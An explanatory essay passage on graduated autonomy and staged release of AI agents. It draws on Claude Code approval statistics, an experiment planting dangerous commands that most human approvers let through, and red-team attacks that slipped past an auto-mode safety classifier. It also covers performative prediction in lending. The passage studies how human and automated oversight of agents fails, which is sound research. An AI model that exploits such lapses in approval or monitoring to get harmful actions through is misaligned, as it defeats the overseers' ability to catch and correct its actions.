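A system with permission to take part in real decisions usually suggests them first, then acts after a person approves, and finally acts alone. Many researchers and developers now recommend graduated autonomy for agents, in which people relax approval requirements only as the agent proves reliable. People may still have to approve high-stakes or irreversible actions. One product can also combine these levels. OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some risky tasks.

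In practice, users extend an agent's permissions without any formal test. Anthropic's study also covers Claude Code, its programming agent, which at the time asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

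Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but do it by watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though an agent that runs without approvals also gives users more chances to interrupt. The study also can't separate the effect of experience from differences between people, since those who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Neither number measures whether users stepped in when they needed to.

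Later figures suggest that many users remove the checks entirely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A lender that did the same would go from reviewing every loan decision to reviewing none because the reviews had become tiresome.

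### Whether approvers are still looking

Graduated autonomy assumes that people who approve actions actually check them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that current agents gradually undermine this checking. The user has to follow a long, fast-moving record of the agent's work while pursuing her own goal. Most requests are harmless, so she learns to approve them by habit. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses the skill she needs to notice a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and present no new experiment, but Anthropic has since published one that supports the first part of their argument.

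Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more other requests.

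Anthropic gave the same commands to the automatic check in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89.0%). The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring both checks would have raised the share caught to just 89.6%.

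The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to make auto mode the default. Its data from real use also favor auto mode but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

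Even if careful professionals do several times better than the testers, the errors they miss seriously weaken the evidence from an approval stage. Suppose the loan system makes ten serious errors in 1,000 proposals and an underwriter catches two. The lender sees two overruled proposals and may conclude that the error rate is 0.2% when it is 1%. The better the system seems, the less carefully the underwriter is likely to check its proposals, which improves its record further. The pass marks in Utah's prescription pilots have the same weakness, because a physician who approved every renewal without reading it would let any system pass.

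The lender can measure how closely its underwriters check proposals by planting errors, as Anthropic did. If it slips 50 wrong proposals into the queue over several months and the underwriters stop 30, they catch about 60%. If they also stop six real errors, the queue probably contained about 6 / 0.60 = 10 real errors in total. This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. The software also has to cancel any planted error that an underwriter approves. The lender can also have underwriters decide a random sample of files before they see the system's proposal.

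Asking for approval less often may help too. Claude Code's users approve 97% of requests for a single action, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before a task. A plan gives people more to disagree about, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an underwriter who reviews 20 large or unusual loans a week will probably read them more closely than one who clicks through 250. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and adding pauses at the most important decisions.

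### When decisions change the next applicants

Some effects of a system appear only after it has been making decisions for a while, because people adapt to it. If the loan system favours steady bank balances, accountants may advise their clients to move savings into the business account before applying. The balances will then look steadier, but the clients will be no more likely to repay. If the system often refuses seasonal businesses, their owners may stop applying.

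A small first stage reveals little about how people will adapt to the system. Accountants have no reason to change their advice when the system decides only one in ten applications, chosen at random. The two groups can also affect each other, since an applicant refused by the system may apply again and reach an underwriter, so the lender should assign each applicant to one group permanently. To see how people adapt, it could introduce the system one region at a time, as hospitals introduce a tool ward by ward, so that everyone in a region faces the same policy.

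Researchers call a prediction performative if using it changes the population it is about. Developers often respond by retraining the model on the newest data. Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining settles down if people respond weakly enough. Under certain mathematical conditions, each change to the model is at most k times as large as the previous one, where

k = εβ / γ.

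Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β measures how sensitive the slope of the training error is to the data, and γ measures how sharply that error curves around its lowest point. If k is 0.5, a change of 8 units leads to further changes of at most 4, 2 and 1. If k is above 1, the model and the applicants may keep changing in response to each other indefinitely.

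That result assumes that the developers see every outcome, whereas the lender sees repayment only for the people it approves. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show how badly retraining can then go wrong, even if applicants don't change. To adapt their example to loans, suppose that 900 of 1,000 applicants are market traders and 100 are web designers, and that all of them would repay. A model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. It gives designers a score of θ and traders a score of −θ, and approves anyone with a score of at least zero.

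If every applicant's outcome were available, retraining would set θ to 0 and the lender would approve everyone. But if θ starts even slightly above zero, the lender approves only the designers. They all repay, so retraining on their results pushes θ to its maximum, where the model is as confident as it can be that designers are better borrowers. No trader ever gets a loan that could prove the model wrong. Real models are less crude, so the example shows only that the problem can occur, not how often it does.

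Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping refused applicants in the training data. For each one, the lender states a range for the chance of repayment, and the training assumes the worst case within that range. After one round of retraining, the distance between this model and the one that full information would have produced is at most proportional to the average of

(1 − O) · (u − l),

where O is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones, and l and u are the ends of the range. The limit is tight if the lender refuses few people or knows a lot about those it refuses. In a simulation of lending, the method came close to the results of retraining with all outcomes. But someone has to supply the ranges. If the lender has no idea whether refused traders would repay, the range is 0 to 1 and the guarantee is weak. Continuing to grant some loans at random would narrow it.

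### How AI developers stage their releases

AI developers have released some models in stages, holding back the most capable version at first. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (numbers set during training). It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a version with 124 million parameters. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. The intervals gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to look for misuse and study how convincing the text was. OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence of misuse before the full release.

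A developer can't withdraw a published model the way it can roll back a canary release. Anyone who had downloaded GPT-2 could keep using it, so OpenAI could only delay the next stage. A few months without apparent problems from a weaker model were also limited evidence about a stronger one.

A company that runs the model on its own computers can choose who uses it and cut off access. OpenAI often starts with its own staff, which is how it discovered the unwanted behaviour of its model for long-running tasks. The rollout of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 began with a restricted group of customers. Such a stage can reveal faults in ordinary work and limits who could misuse the model. It provides much less evidence about misuse, because the selected customers are unlikely to include criminals.

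Anthropic released auto mode in stages, first expanding which customers could use it and then making it the default for some of them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the feature began in March as a preview for Team plan customers and became available to all users in July. On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Large companies still had to switch it on, which gave their administrators time to review it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the following week.

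Anthropic used real sessions from the optional stage, in May and June, to argue for the new default. It also had Apollo Research attack the classifier with artificial examples of harmful actions. After Anthropic fixed the weaknesses that Apollo reported, the classifier missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. Apollo's second round included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement didn't come only from patching known examples.

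The optional stage had no random control group. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, but the people who first adopt such a feature may already be the most productive. If Anthropic had made auto mode the default for a random tenth of new users, it could have compared them with the rest. The comparison would also have included cautious users who would never have switched it on themselves.
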